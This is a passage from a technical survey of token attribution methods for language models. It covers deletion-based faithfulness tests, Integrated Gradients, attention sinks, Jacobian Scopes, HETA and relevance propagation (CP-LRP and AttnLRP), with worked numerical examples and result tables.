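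Huang and Chan found the same problem in "soft" tests, which randomly keep or zero each embedding with a probability set by its attribution score. On film reviews, random attribution scores did better than plain gradients on the soft version of sufficiency (0.132 versus 0.087, where higher is better) because they kept more of the review, an average of 80 tokens versus 21. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models they tested.

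### The original answer or a new one

After removing part of the prompt, the analyst can either compute the probability of the original answer or have the model generate a new one. Nguyen recommends re-scoring the original answer, which gives a smooth score without sampling noise. However, the model still conditions on the earlier words of that answer, which can keep the probability of later words high even after the part of the prompt those later words came from is removed.

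Generating a new answer shows what a user would see, and it is the only option for a service that returns text without probabilities, but it requires a way to compare the new text with the original. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* uses a separate model to check whether the new text implies the original sentence, and also reports a version that re-scores the original. When new text was generated, removing the supporting sentences had a limited effect for every attribution method, because a model can write plausible text from memory. The results also depend on how the texts are compared. Methods based on word matching looked better with cosine similarity, which rewards shared wording.

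### Random orders, sample size and error bars

The area between curves has a natural zero, but most other scores do not, so they need to be compared with a random baseline. In Huang and Chan's deletion test with Llama, averaged over three datasets, Integrated Gradients scored 0.245, compared with 0.231 for random attributions and 0.286 for Value Zeroing, the best method. A single random order can score well by chance, so DeYoung and colleagues average over ten. Nguyen compared Integrated Gradients with five random orders on the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, removing or restoring 12 tokens. The Integrated Gradients ranking beat the random ones for 91% of target tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion.

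Achtibat and colleagues used 4,000 samples per text dataset, and their own method scored 2.50 on film reviews, with a standard error of 0.05. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses 200 per dataset to save computation. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 200 reviews it would have been about 0.22. That is still small enough to distinguish 2.50 from the 0.12 of gradient × input, but too large to separate the two runners-up, at 1.72 and 1.61. Running all methods on the same prompts helps, because the analyst can then calculate the difference between two methods on each prompt and report the standard error of those differences.

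### Answer-location and completeness checks

Some evaluations check whether the highest score falls on the answer. Achtibat and colleagues do this with SQuAD v2, a dataset of questions about short passages. They count how often the top-scored token lies inside the answer, and measure the overlap between the answer and all positively scored tokens. They call this a test of plausibility, because it assumes that the model relied only on the marked answer. It is the only test they ran on Mixtral 8x7b, the only mixture-of-experts model in their study, so their Mixtral results are not evidence of faithfulness as deletion tests measure it.

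Two methods can rank differently on the two properties, even with the same model and data. On film reviews in ERASER, attention weights agreed better than LIME with the evidence people had marked (0.417 against 0.280). But LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of many random removals, had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

An answer-location test can measure faithfulness if the analyst knows what the model relies on. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol in which the analyst plants an artificial cue in the training data, confirms that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the attribution ranks the cue near the top. This requires training a model specifically for the test.

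A completeness check tests only whether the scores add up to the right total. It can reveal a bug or too few integration steps, but Sarpong and Commey point out that methods built to satisfy completeness pass trivially. A ranking can also be useful even when the total is wrong. On OLMoE, Nguyen found only weak correlations between the size of the completeness error and the ranking's advantage over random orders (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

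### Deletion in an expert model

In a mixture-of-experts model, removing a token can also change which experts process the tokens after it. Later tokens' vectors depend on the removed token through attention, and the router computes its scores from those vectors. If the experts change, the drop in the target score reflects both the loss of the token's content and the effect of switching experts. This is inferred from the architecture rather than measured. Nguyen reports how the ranking performed in a deletion test on OLMoE, but not how often the expert selection changed.

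The choice of replacement can also affect which experts run. In the early layers of DeepSeek-V4, which choose experts by token ID, replacing a prompt token with an end-of-sequence token would change the experts at that position, while zeroing its embedding and keeping the ID would not.

Logging changes in expert selection would take little extra work. After each token removal, the analyst can record the share of originally selected experts that remains at each expert layer and each later position. Comparing these shares with those for random removals would show whether removing highly ranked tokens changes the selection more. The log would also show whether a method that ignores expert switching does badly mainly on prompts where many experts change.

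The analyst can also run the test twice, once letting the router choose experts again and once with frozen routing. Huang and Chan did the equivalent for attention, either recomputing the attention weights after each change or reusing the original ones. Their own method had the best average comprehensiveness on both main models when the weights were recomputed, but no method clearly led when they were reused. Expert selection could have a similar effect, though their experiments did not test this. Letting the router choose again shows how the model would actually behave without the token. Frozen routing is the matching test for an attribution that held expert selection fixed, because Nguyen's rule requires the test to fix whatever the contract fixes.

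## Gradient methods and their adaptation to language models

Gradient methods need access to the model's weights. Most of them start from the same quantity, which one backward pass computes for every token at once. If e_t is the embedding of token t and f is the target score, this quantity is

g_t = ∂f/∂e_t

This vector has as many entries as the embedding, so each method needs a rule for turning it into one number.

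### From a gradient vector to a token score

Saliency scores each token by the length of its gradient, ‖g_t‖₂. Liu and colleagues prove that, to first order, this length is the largest change in f that a small change to the token's embedding can cause, per unit of that change's size. The score is never negative, so it cannot separate tokens that raised the prediction from tokens that lowered it.

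Gradient × input usually sums the products of embedding and gradient entries, which gives the signed score e_t · g_t. Liu and colleagues take the length of these products instead, ‖e_t ⊙ g_t‖₂, which discards the sign. The choice can reverse a ranking even when embeddings have only two entries:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Saliency | 3.16 | 1.41 |
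| Gradient × input, sum | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × input, length | 3.61 | 1.41 |

If a token's embedding has two dimensions, with gradient × input products of 3 and −2, the products sum to 1, but the vector they form has a length of about 3.6. Two papers that report results for "gradient × input" may therefore have tested different methods, one scoring tokens by the sum and the other by the length.

### Noise and saturation

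A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change, so it can differ greatly from the effect of removing a token, which is a large change. For example, the graph of f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) looks like a straight line, and moving x from 0 to 1 raises f by about 1. But its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11, so the gradient at any one point is almost useless for predicting the overall trend. Deep networks are prone to this because every layer bends the function a little, and the chain rule multiplies the slopes of dozens of layers.

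SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models while they run, gives the formula as

SmoothGrad_t = (1/n) Σ_k ∂f(e + ε_k)/∂e_t, with ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²I)

This takes n backward passes. In the example, noise with σ = 0.01 averages out the ripple and recovers a slope of about 1. Much smaller noise would leave the ripple, and noise that is too large would blur the differences between tokens.

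Saturation is a different problem, and averaging gradients over nearby points does little to fix it. If f = min(a + b, 1) and a = b = 1, the sum is 2, so small changes to a or b don't affect f and both gradients are 0. Gradient × input therefore gives 0 to both inputs, although together they raise f from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 brings the sum below 1 in only about 8% of samples, so it gives each input an average gradient of about 0.08. Leave-one-out also gives 0 to both, as it does whenever two inputs supply the same evidence.

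### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline e′ to the real input. For entry j of token t, the attribution is

IG_tj = (e_tj − e′_tj) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂e_tj dα

The token's score is the sum over j. In the saturation example with a zero baseline, the path runs through (α, α). Since a + b equals 2α, both gradients are 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards. Each integral is 0.5, and so is each score. The scores add up to 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), so completeness holds.

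Completeness also implies sensitivity. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that sensitivity requires an input to receive nonzero attribution if changing only that input from its baseline value changes the output. The plain gradient violates sensitivity when the function is flat at the input, because the gradient there is zero. Integrated Gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores even if they are implemented differently.

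Implementations of integrated gradients approximate the integral by averaging gradients at m points, or steps. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) uses the points α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. With m = 1, the only point is the real input, and *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) notes that the method then reduces to a plain gradient method if the baseline is zero. In the saturation example, m = 5 gives 0.4 to each input and leaves 20% of the output unexplained, while m = 25 gives 0.48 to each.

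Language models can need far more steps. For the instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model, Nguyen measured an unexplained share of 72% with 8 steps, 27% with 128 and still 13% with 2,048. An analyst can add steps until this share is acceptably small. In mixture-of-experts models, however, extra steps do not reliably help, because the router reselects experts along the path. Nguyen also ran the code on a linear model, where the correct scores are known, which is an easy way to rule out a bug.

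Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding as the baseline for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that a left-to-right model has never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information. Masked diffusion models do have a natural baseline, since their training repeatedly replaces tokens with a mask token. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average input and random samples from the training data. Averaging over many sampled baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them but multiplies the computation. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) tries to avoid this extra computation by turning the sampling of baselines into a weighting of points along a single path.

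Integrated Gradients explains the change in a model's output between a baseline and the input, so a score of zero is not always an error. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) present f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) as a failure of the method, because it gives no attribution at the input (0, 0) from the baseline (−1, −1). But f is 0 at both points, so there is no change to explain and zero is the right answer for this baseline. The difficulty is that the analyst may have wanted to explain a different change.

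### Paths between tokens

Integrated gradients averages the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as the zero vector, to a token's embedding, such as that of "France". The points in between don't correspond to any token, and the model was not trained on them, but the integral gives their gradients equal weight.

Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2 a text from which it predicted whether a person was "liberal" or "conservative". Saliency attributed "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia", while Integrated Gradients put disproportionate weight on the first few tokens. They found that at α ≈ 0.01 on the integration path, the gradients were very large and fell off roughly exponentially with position, so the start of the text dominated. At intermediate values of α, the largest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and". The pattern of gradients matched saliency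 only near α = 1.

Normalisation probably contributes to the large gradients. It divides a vector by its size, so the same small change alters the direction of a scaled-down embedding much more than that of a full-sized one. Liu and colleagues also score each token by the length of its Integrated Gradients vector instead of the sum of the vector's entries. Positive and negative entries cancel in a sum but both add to the length, so their test may understate how well the signed version performs.

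Nguyen cites two methods that change the integration path. One is Discretized Integrated Gradients, which Sanyal and Ren proposed in 2021. It replaces the straight line with a chain of points close to the embeddings of real words. The model's inputs are then more like those it was trained on, but the method has to search for suitable words and leaves larger gaps between points.

Sequential Integrated Gradients, which Enguehard proposed in 2023, moves one token at a time from its baseline and keeps all the others at their real values. This avoids the unnatural path of Integrated Gradients because the input is always a nearly complete sentence. But completeness now applies to each token separately, so apart from normalisation, a token's score equals its leave-one-out score, the change in f when only that token is replaced by its baseline. Both inputs in the saturation example therefore get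 0 again, and the method loses the property that made Integrated Gradients useful for redundant evidence.

### The first-token sink

An attention sink is a token that receives a very large share of attention while carrying little information. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the highest attention weight in 98% of the heads in Llama and similar models. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces this to the causal mask, under which every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its vector is therefore unaffected by the rest of the text, making it a stable place for heads to put unneeded attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that attention sinks keep the model from mixing information between tokens too much.

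The attention sink at the first token attracts attribution because a change to that token's embedding reaches every later position through most heads, and the backward pass adds up all those routes. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured a gradient amplification of about 24 to 29 at the first position, even after another token had become the main sink. In models with gated attention, which can scale down a head's output, the amplification was about 6.

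The large score partly reflects the model's dependence on the opening marker. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that removing the marker from a model trained with it greatly reduces performance. But the score doesn't help a reader who wants to know which part of the prompt mattered. In cases like Nguyen's OLMoE experiment, the clean solution is to hold the marker fixed, as Nguyen does with generated text, by giving it its real value in the baseline. The other scores then explain the remaining change in output.

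Sinks also affect the choice of replacement token in deletion tests. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that an end-of-sequence token inserted into a text became the strongest sink in 88–95% of cases in the ungated model. The CAGE and DeltaTrace tests, which replace prompt text with this token, may therefore redirect attention as well as remove information. Liu and colleagues chose padding tokens for one of their tests to avoid this, but Qwen2.5 uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text.

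### Gradients inside attention

Gradient-weighted attention rollout, also known as GAE, takes gradients with respect to the attention weights instead of the embeddings. For each layer l with attention matrices A, it computes

Ā_l = mean over heads of max(0, A ⊙ ∂f/∂A)

R = (I + Ā_L) ⋯ (I + Ā_1)

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, and the product tracks influence through all L layers. The row of R for the target position has one number per token, so there is no vector to reduce to a single score. Multiplying attention by the gradient corrects for cases where a head gives a token a high weight but the token has little effect on the output. A weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 2 contributes 0.4.

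GAE needs only one backward pass, but it requires storing every attention matrix, and their size grows with the square of the prompt length. It also leaves out evidence against the prediction and any change that the feedforward blocks make. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* adds that the method uses only the final state, not the change from a baseline, so saturation affects it too. Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM also combines attention with gradients, but it adds up the layers instead of multiplying them.

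Attention has its own form of saturation. Suppose a head's output adds Σ_j a_j c_j to the target score, where a_j is the attention weight on token j and c_j is what that token's value would contribute at full weight. The gradient for the raw attention score s_j, before the softmax, is

∂f/∂s_j = a_j (c_j − Σ_k a_k c_k)

If two tokens hold the same fact, each with weight 0.5 and c = 4, the bracket is 4 − 4 = 0. Neither token's score gets a gradient, because lowering one score moves weight to the other token. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proposes recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the weights out. If the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the third token contributes nothing, the first two scores each get a gradient of 0.4 × (4 − 3.2) = 0.32, up to a constant factor. The method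 also freezes layer normalisation in the backward pass and adjusts the size of gradients. The result is not the model's true gradient, so the usual guarantees do not apply and only a faithfulness test can justify it.

### Jacobian Scopes

The methods of Liu and colleagues stay with one backward pass and change what they differentiate. Let y be the model's final normalised vector at the last position, which the unembedding matrix W turns into logits. The score of token t is

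‖vᵀ J_t‖₂, where J_t = ∂y/∂e_t

and v is a direction chosen to match the question. Computing J_t in full would take thousands of backward passes. The product vᵀJ_t needs only one, because it is the gradient of the single number vᵀy.

- Semantic Scope sets v to the target token's row of W. This makes vᵀy the token's logit, so the method is ordinary saliency.
- Temperature Scope sets v to y divided by its own length. The length of y scales all the logits together, so it controls how confident the prediction is.
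- Fisher Scope sets v to the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole predicted distribution most.

The third choice takes some extra mathematics. The natural measure of change in a distribution is KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Its gradient at the real input is therefore zero, and the leading term is quadratic. Liu and colleagues show that its coefficients depend only on J_t and on the matrix

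F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) W

where p holds the predicted probabilities. Fisher Scope keeps only the top eigenvector of F. On Llama-3.2 1B this covered about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, yet using 256 eigenvectors improved the deletion scores only slightly. The method suits translation, where a phrase may have several good renderings and explaining one arbitrary next word would miss the rest.

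The main test removed the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability, over 1,000 passages per dataset. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a story passage, and the second dataset is German–English translation. More negative scores are better:

| Method | Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation, zeros | Gemma-3 4B, translation, padding |
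|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −0.42 |
| Gradient × input | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.06 | −0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −1.55 | −0.99 | −0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.20 | −0.46 |

All the gradient methods clearly beat random removal. The differences among them are mostly small, although Integrated Gradients does poorly on Llama. The reported 10 wins out of 12 come from comparing the best of three scopes with the better of two gradient baselines, picked from the same results, which slightly favours the scopes. The last two columns show that the ranking also depends on the replacement used in the test. With zeros, Integrated Gradients wins on Gemma-3 4B, but with padding it falls behind Fisher and Temperature Scope. No single ranking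 of these methods holds across models and uses. For steering, *GrAInS* found Integrated Gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried.

Fisher and Temperature Scope compute attributions without using the target token, yet they do at least as well as the other methods in most settings. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that shift the whole output distribution are also the ones that likely predictions depend on. These two methods are therefore convenient when the right answer is unknown, but their results also mean that a good score on this test is weak evidence that a method can explain why the model produced one word over another.

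### HETA: adding curvature

Pramanik and colleagues argue that first derivatives miss too much in language models. HETA, their method, combines three quantities for each token i and a target token at position T:

score_i = M_i (β S_i + γ I_i)

M_i is a gate computed by tracing attention through the layers along paths that end at the target, weighting each path by the size of the value vectors, and dividing by the total so that the gates sum to 1. Pramanik and colleagues call this causal gating because a token with no path to the target gets a score of 0. In an ordinary decoder, though, softmax gives every earlier token some weight, so the gate mostly reduces scores and rarely sets them to 0.

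S_i measures curvature, using the matrix H of second derivatives of the target's log-probability. For 512 tokens with 4,096 entries each, H would have about 4.4 trillion entries, so HETA never builds it. It multiplies H by random vectors r_k of +1s and −1s instead, which an extra backward pass can do:

S_i = (1/m) Σ_k ‖Π_i H Π_i r_k‖₁

Π_i selects the entries that belong to token i. The information gain I_i is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the full prompt and with token i masked. β and γ are both 0.5 in the experiments. All three quantities are non-negative, so HETA cannot show that a token counted against the prediction.

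The curvature term does only part of what it is meant to do. Because Π_i appears on both sides of H, the formula includes interactions among the entries of a token's embedding but not interactions between tokens. For the product x₁x₂, only the mixed second derivatives are nonzero, so both inputs would get S = 0. Curvature does not solve saturation either. For f = min(a + b, 1) at a = b = 1, the gradient and the second derivatives are 0, and masking one input changes nothing, so every term inside HETA's bracket is 0. Smooth functions behave much the same. Pramanik and colleagues use log(1 + exp(z)) as an example of a function whose gradient nearly vanishes, but at z = −5 its slope and curvature are both about 0.007. Curvature does help near a peak or a valley, where the slope is close to 0 but the function bends.

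The experiments cover four models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. LongRA, one of the datasets, puts distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". The results for GPT-J 6B on LongRA depend heavily on the type of test:

| Test | HETA | Best other method | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft comprehensiveness | 10.3 | 2.05 | 1.87 |
| Soft sufficiency | 2.31 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
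| AOPC, deletion | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| AOPC, insertion | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

HETA's fivefold lead on the soft tests almost disappears when the test removes tokens in order. GiLOT, the close competitor in the last two rows, does not appear in the soft tests, but HETA's lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks just as sharply. Soft tests respond to the size of scores as well as their order, which is the problem Huang and Chan identified. One of HETA's own ablations is also evidence of this. Giving every token an equal gate multiplies all the scores by the same constant and so cannot change their order, yet soft comprehensiveness was 3.89 with equal gates and 4.31 with no gate.

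Better support comes from an experiment that replaced the internal contributions of individual tokens with those from a reference run. On GPT-J, HETA's ranking correlated at 0.78 with the measured effects, compared with 0.53 without the gate and 0.41 for plain gradients, so the gate seems to improve the ranking. Curvature alone was the least stable variant, varying more than three times as much as the full method under small input noise.

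Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 passages that join an irrelevant story excerpt to a science text containing the answer. They define a method's score as the share of its attribution on the evidence minus the share on the story. The shares sum to 1, so the score cannot exceed 1. The paper reports 5.10 for HETA on Llama-3.1 70B and 3.78 for the runner-up, so it must have used a different formula for these numbers.

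The reported running time and memory use raise similar doubts. The paper says HETA takes about 1.4 times as long as gradient or perturbation methods. It reports 455 seconds for 1,000 examples on GPT-J, and gives the same figure for prompts of 512 and 1,024 tokens. But the information term alone needs one forward pass per token. For a 512-token prompt on a 6-billion-parameter model, that is roughly 3 quadrillion operations, which would take about ten seconds per example at the peak speed of the A100 chip used, compared with the reported half a second. The paper also reports running Llama-3.1 70B in 50 to 75 GB of memory without mentioning compression, although the model's weights alone take 140 GB at the usual 16 bits each. Counting passes is a safer way to estimate how much computation each method needs. A Jacobian Scope takes one backward pass, a coarse run of Integrated Gradients takes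 about 20, and HETA takes at least one forward pass and one curvature product for every token in the prompt.

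## Relevance propagation through a dense transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass, like the fastest gradient methods. At certain operations, it replaces the derivative with another rule, because some parts of a transformer respond to tiny changes in misleading ways. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identify attention heads and layer normalisation as the main sources of unreliable gradient explanations.

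### The rules, operation by operation

Relevance starts as the target score, such as the logit of "Paris", and moves backward through the model one operation at a time. R_j is the relevance of an operation's output j, and R_i is the relevance of its input i. Achtibat and colleagues derive every rule of their method, AttnLRP, by approximating the operation with a linear function and dividing R_j among the inputs in proportion to their terms in that function. If the function also has a constant term, that term can receive a share of R_j too.

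A linear layer z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j needs no approximation, and the recipe gives the ε-rule:

R_i = Σ_j w_ji x_i · R_j / (z_j + ε)

The tiny number ε has the same sign as z_j and prevents division by zero. For example, if z = 2x₁ − x₂ with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, then z = 4. If z has relevance 4, x₁ receives 6 and x₂ receives −2. The bias b_j receives a share of the relevance, as if it were another input. A residual connection is also a sum, so the same rule splits its relevance between the block's output and the vector that bypassed the block.

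An activation function such as SiLU acts on each entry separately, so each input gets all of its output's relevance: R_i = R_j. This identity rule gives a different result from gradient × input wherever the function's slope differs from the ratio of output to input. At z = −2, SiLU outputs −0.24 and has a slope of −0.09. If the output's relevance is −0.24, the identity rule assigns the input −0.24, while gradient × input assigns it +0.18.

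Gradient × input fails more completely at normalisation layers. RMSNorm divides a vector by its own size, so doubling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. The products of gradient and input therefore sum to almost zero over the vector's entries, and a linear approximation at the real input assigns nearly all the relevance to its constant term. Achtibat and colleagues put the constant term's share at 99% for LayerNorm with common settings. Ali and colleagues solve this by treating the divisor as fixed, so that each entry is multiplied by a fixed number and the identity rule applies. AttnLRP uses the same rule, derived from an approximation around the zero vector. Under this rule, no entry receives positive or negative relevance for its effect on the divisor.

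Transformers multiply computed values in three places: queries by keys, attention weights by value vectors, and the two halves of a gated feedforward block. For z = ab, the linear approximation at the real input has two terms, and each equals ab. Giving each factor its full term would double the total relevance at every product. AttnLRP therefore gives each factor half:

R_a = R_b = R_j / 2

Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among contributors, give the same split when the baseline is zero. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so both factors contribute equally.

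An attention head's output combines a sum with products: O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip, where A holds the attention weights and V the value vectors. The ε-rule first divides the relevance among the terms of the sum, and the half-and-half rule then divides each term between its weight and its value. The result for the weight is

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip · R_jp / (2O_jp + ε)

The formula for the value V_ip is the same except that the sum runs over j.

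The last rule concerns the softmax, which turns attention scores x_i into weights s_i. With R_i as the relevance of weight s_i, the relevance of the score is

R(x_i) = x_i · (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

The softmax rule comes from multiplying the derivative of s_j with respect to x_i by x_i and by R_j/s_j, then summing over j. The derivative is s_i(1 − s_i) when i = j and −s_i s_j otherwise. The scores usually receive less than the full relevance, and the rest stays with the constant term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that a softmax over N zeros still outputs 1/N for each, so part of its output does not come from the scores.

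Because of this choice, AttnLRP's token scores do not add up to the logit, so a completeness check cannot validate the code. Also, when one attention weight is close to 1, the bracket in the formula approaches zero and almost no relevance reaches the attention scores. Inside attention, the values still receive their half of the relevance. A softmax at the model's output has no second path for relevance, so Achtibat and colleagues start from a logit and leave that softmax out.

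### Why the older softmax rules blew up

Earlier versions of LRP for transformers required relevance to be conserved, so they could not leave any of it with the constant. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Voita and colleagues (2021) spread the constant's share evenly over the scores, while Ding and colleagues (2017) and Chefer and colleagues (2021) passed each weight's relevance directly to its score.

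Both rules can assign relevance to a score of zero. This causes a problem only one step further back, where the ε-rule divides by that score. Suppose a query and a key have two entries each, and the products of matching entries are 1.5 and −1.5. The score is 0, but the softmax still gives it a positive weight. If that weight has relevance 1, the identity rule passes all of it to the score. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the ε-rule then assigns about 1.5 million to one product and −1.5 million to the other. AttnLRP prevents this because the factor x_i in front of the bracket gives a score of zero zero relevance.

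In a real model the error compounds over the layers. Achtibat and colleagues used all four rules to attribute one Llama 2-7b answer about the 1922 Everest expedition. With either of the older rules, the relevances ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ and the heatmap looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and the method of Ali and colleagues, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

### Holding attention weights constant

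Ali and colleagues' method, CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance passes through the softmax. The values receive all of a head's relevance, and the queries and keys receive none.

A single attention head with scalar values illustrates the difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. Suppose the token "is" attends to "France" and to itself with scores of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and 0, the head outputs 3. CP-LRP assigns all 3 units of relevance to "France". AttnLRP splits them equally between the value of "France" and its attention weight, 1.5 each. The softmax rule then converts the weight's 1.5 into 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5), or about 0.41, for the score, which the query and key share equally.

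| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| "France", through its value | 3 | 1.500 |
| "France", through its key | 0 | 0.206 |
| "is", through its query | 0 | 0.206 |
| Constant in the softmax | 0 | 1.088 |

CP-LRP explains what the head copied, and AttnLRP also partly explains why the head attended where it did. In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" may matter mostly by shaping the query that directs attention to "France". CP-LRP would assign it no relevance for that effect.

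As a side effect of AttnLRP, each product on a route halves the relevance that continues along it. If a fact reaches the answer by passing through three heads in a row as a value, the source token receives through that route one eighth of the relevance it would receive under CP-LRP.

### The rules as a modified gradient

An ordinary backward pass is enough to apply these rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that each rule equals gradient × input on a slightly rewritten model. The rewritten model produces exactly the same outputs, but some values are marked as constant for the backward pass, which is a standard feature of automatic differentiation. Square brackets mark these values in the table.

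| Operation | Rewritten forward computation |
|---|---|
| Linear layer or sum | Unchanged |
| Softmax | Unchanged |
| SiLU | z · [SiLU(z) / z] |
| RMSNorm | x / [root mean square of x], times the learned weights |
| Product, AttnLRP | ½ab + [½ab] |
| Attention weights times values, CP-LRP | [A] · V |

To check the product rule, let g be the gradient that arrives at z = ab, so the relevance of z is zg. Only the first half of the rewritten formula contributes to the gradient, so the gradient for a is ½bg. Multiplying by a gives ½abg, which is half of zg, as the rule requires. For a linear layer, the gradient for x_i is Σ_j w_ji g_j. Since g_j equals R_j/z_j, multiplying by x_i gives the ε-rule with ε = 0.

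This version never divides by an activation in the backward pass, so it needs no ε. It also helps explain the numerical explosions. Relevance here is always an activation times a gradient, so a zero activation has zero relevance. Under the older softmax rules, a zero activation could receive nonzero relevance.

LXT, a software library by Achtibat and colleagues, now recommends this approach. Its original implementation, described in LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version*, substitutes a custom backward function for each common operation and remains useful for debugging. LXT's *Quickstart* gives the procedure for the faster version:

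1. Patch the model's code, then load the model.
2. Switch off gradients for the weights, which saves memory.
3. Run the prompt from its embeddings, with gradients switched on for them.
4. Start the backward pass from one logit.
5. Multiply each embedding by its gradient and sum over the entries.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that the modified gradient was 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as LXT's explicit version on Llama-3.2-1B and 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT.

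The same decomposition paper suggests checking a CP-LRP implementation by setting all the model's biases to zero and confirming that the token scores add up to the logit. AttnLRP would fail this check even when implemented correctly, because of the constant in its softmax rule.

LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* lists Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT and GPT-2 as supported, but warns that attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed toward the first token. GPT-2's logits are mostly negative. This does not affect its predictions, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, but relevance then starts from a negative number, which can flip the signs of the token scores on short prompts. The library's remedy is to start the backward pass with 1 at the chosen token and −1/N at each of the others, where N is the size of the vocabulary, so that the scores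 explain the chosen token's logit minus roughly the average logit. The licence terms describe LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific use, so companies should read them too.

### Results on Llama 2, and a mixed picture since

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues tested next-word prediction by Llama 2-7b on Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens. They measured the area between the deletion curves, where higher is better:

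| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 10.93 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −2.22 |

The standard errors are about 0.13, so chance does not explain the order. AttnLRP and gradient × input treat linear layers and softmax identically, so the whole gap between 0.18 and 10.93 comes from how they treat activations, normalisation and products.

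The other comparisons are less clear-cut. Gradient-weighted rollout beat CP-LRP and came close to AttnLRP, although it ignores the feedforward blocks and all evidence against the prediction. On film reviews it fell slightly behind CP-LRP. Integrated Gradients ran with only 20 steps, which is few for a language model, so the method may be better than its score of 4.05 suggests. The largest improvement over CP-LRP came in a different kind of test on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model in which relevance also has to pass through a router.

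Relevance reaches every hidden unit on its way to the input, so the same pass ranks neurons as well as tokens. On Phi-1.5, a small language model, Achtibat and colleagues asked which neurons led it to continue "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One neuron in layer 17 stood out, and the texts that activated it most were about cold weather. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified a neuron in layer 18 that AttnLRP had linked to sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Intervening on the model is a better test than inspecting a heatmap, but this is one hand-picked case, and amplifying the second neuron might have changed the output by itself.

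*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) complicated the ranking with evidence from other models. It used about 28,600 sentences in which a noun that differs in number from the subject stands between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The target score was the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus that of the other form, and a correct attribution would highlight the subject. The comparison also included ALTI-Logit, which splits the final vector into the contributions of the attention and feedforward blocks. It traces the attention part back to the tokens with the weights held constant, but does not trace the feedforward part.

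The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. A sentence scores 1 if the subject has the highest attribution, ½ if it ranks second, and so on.

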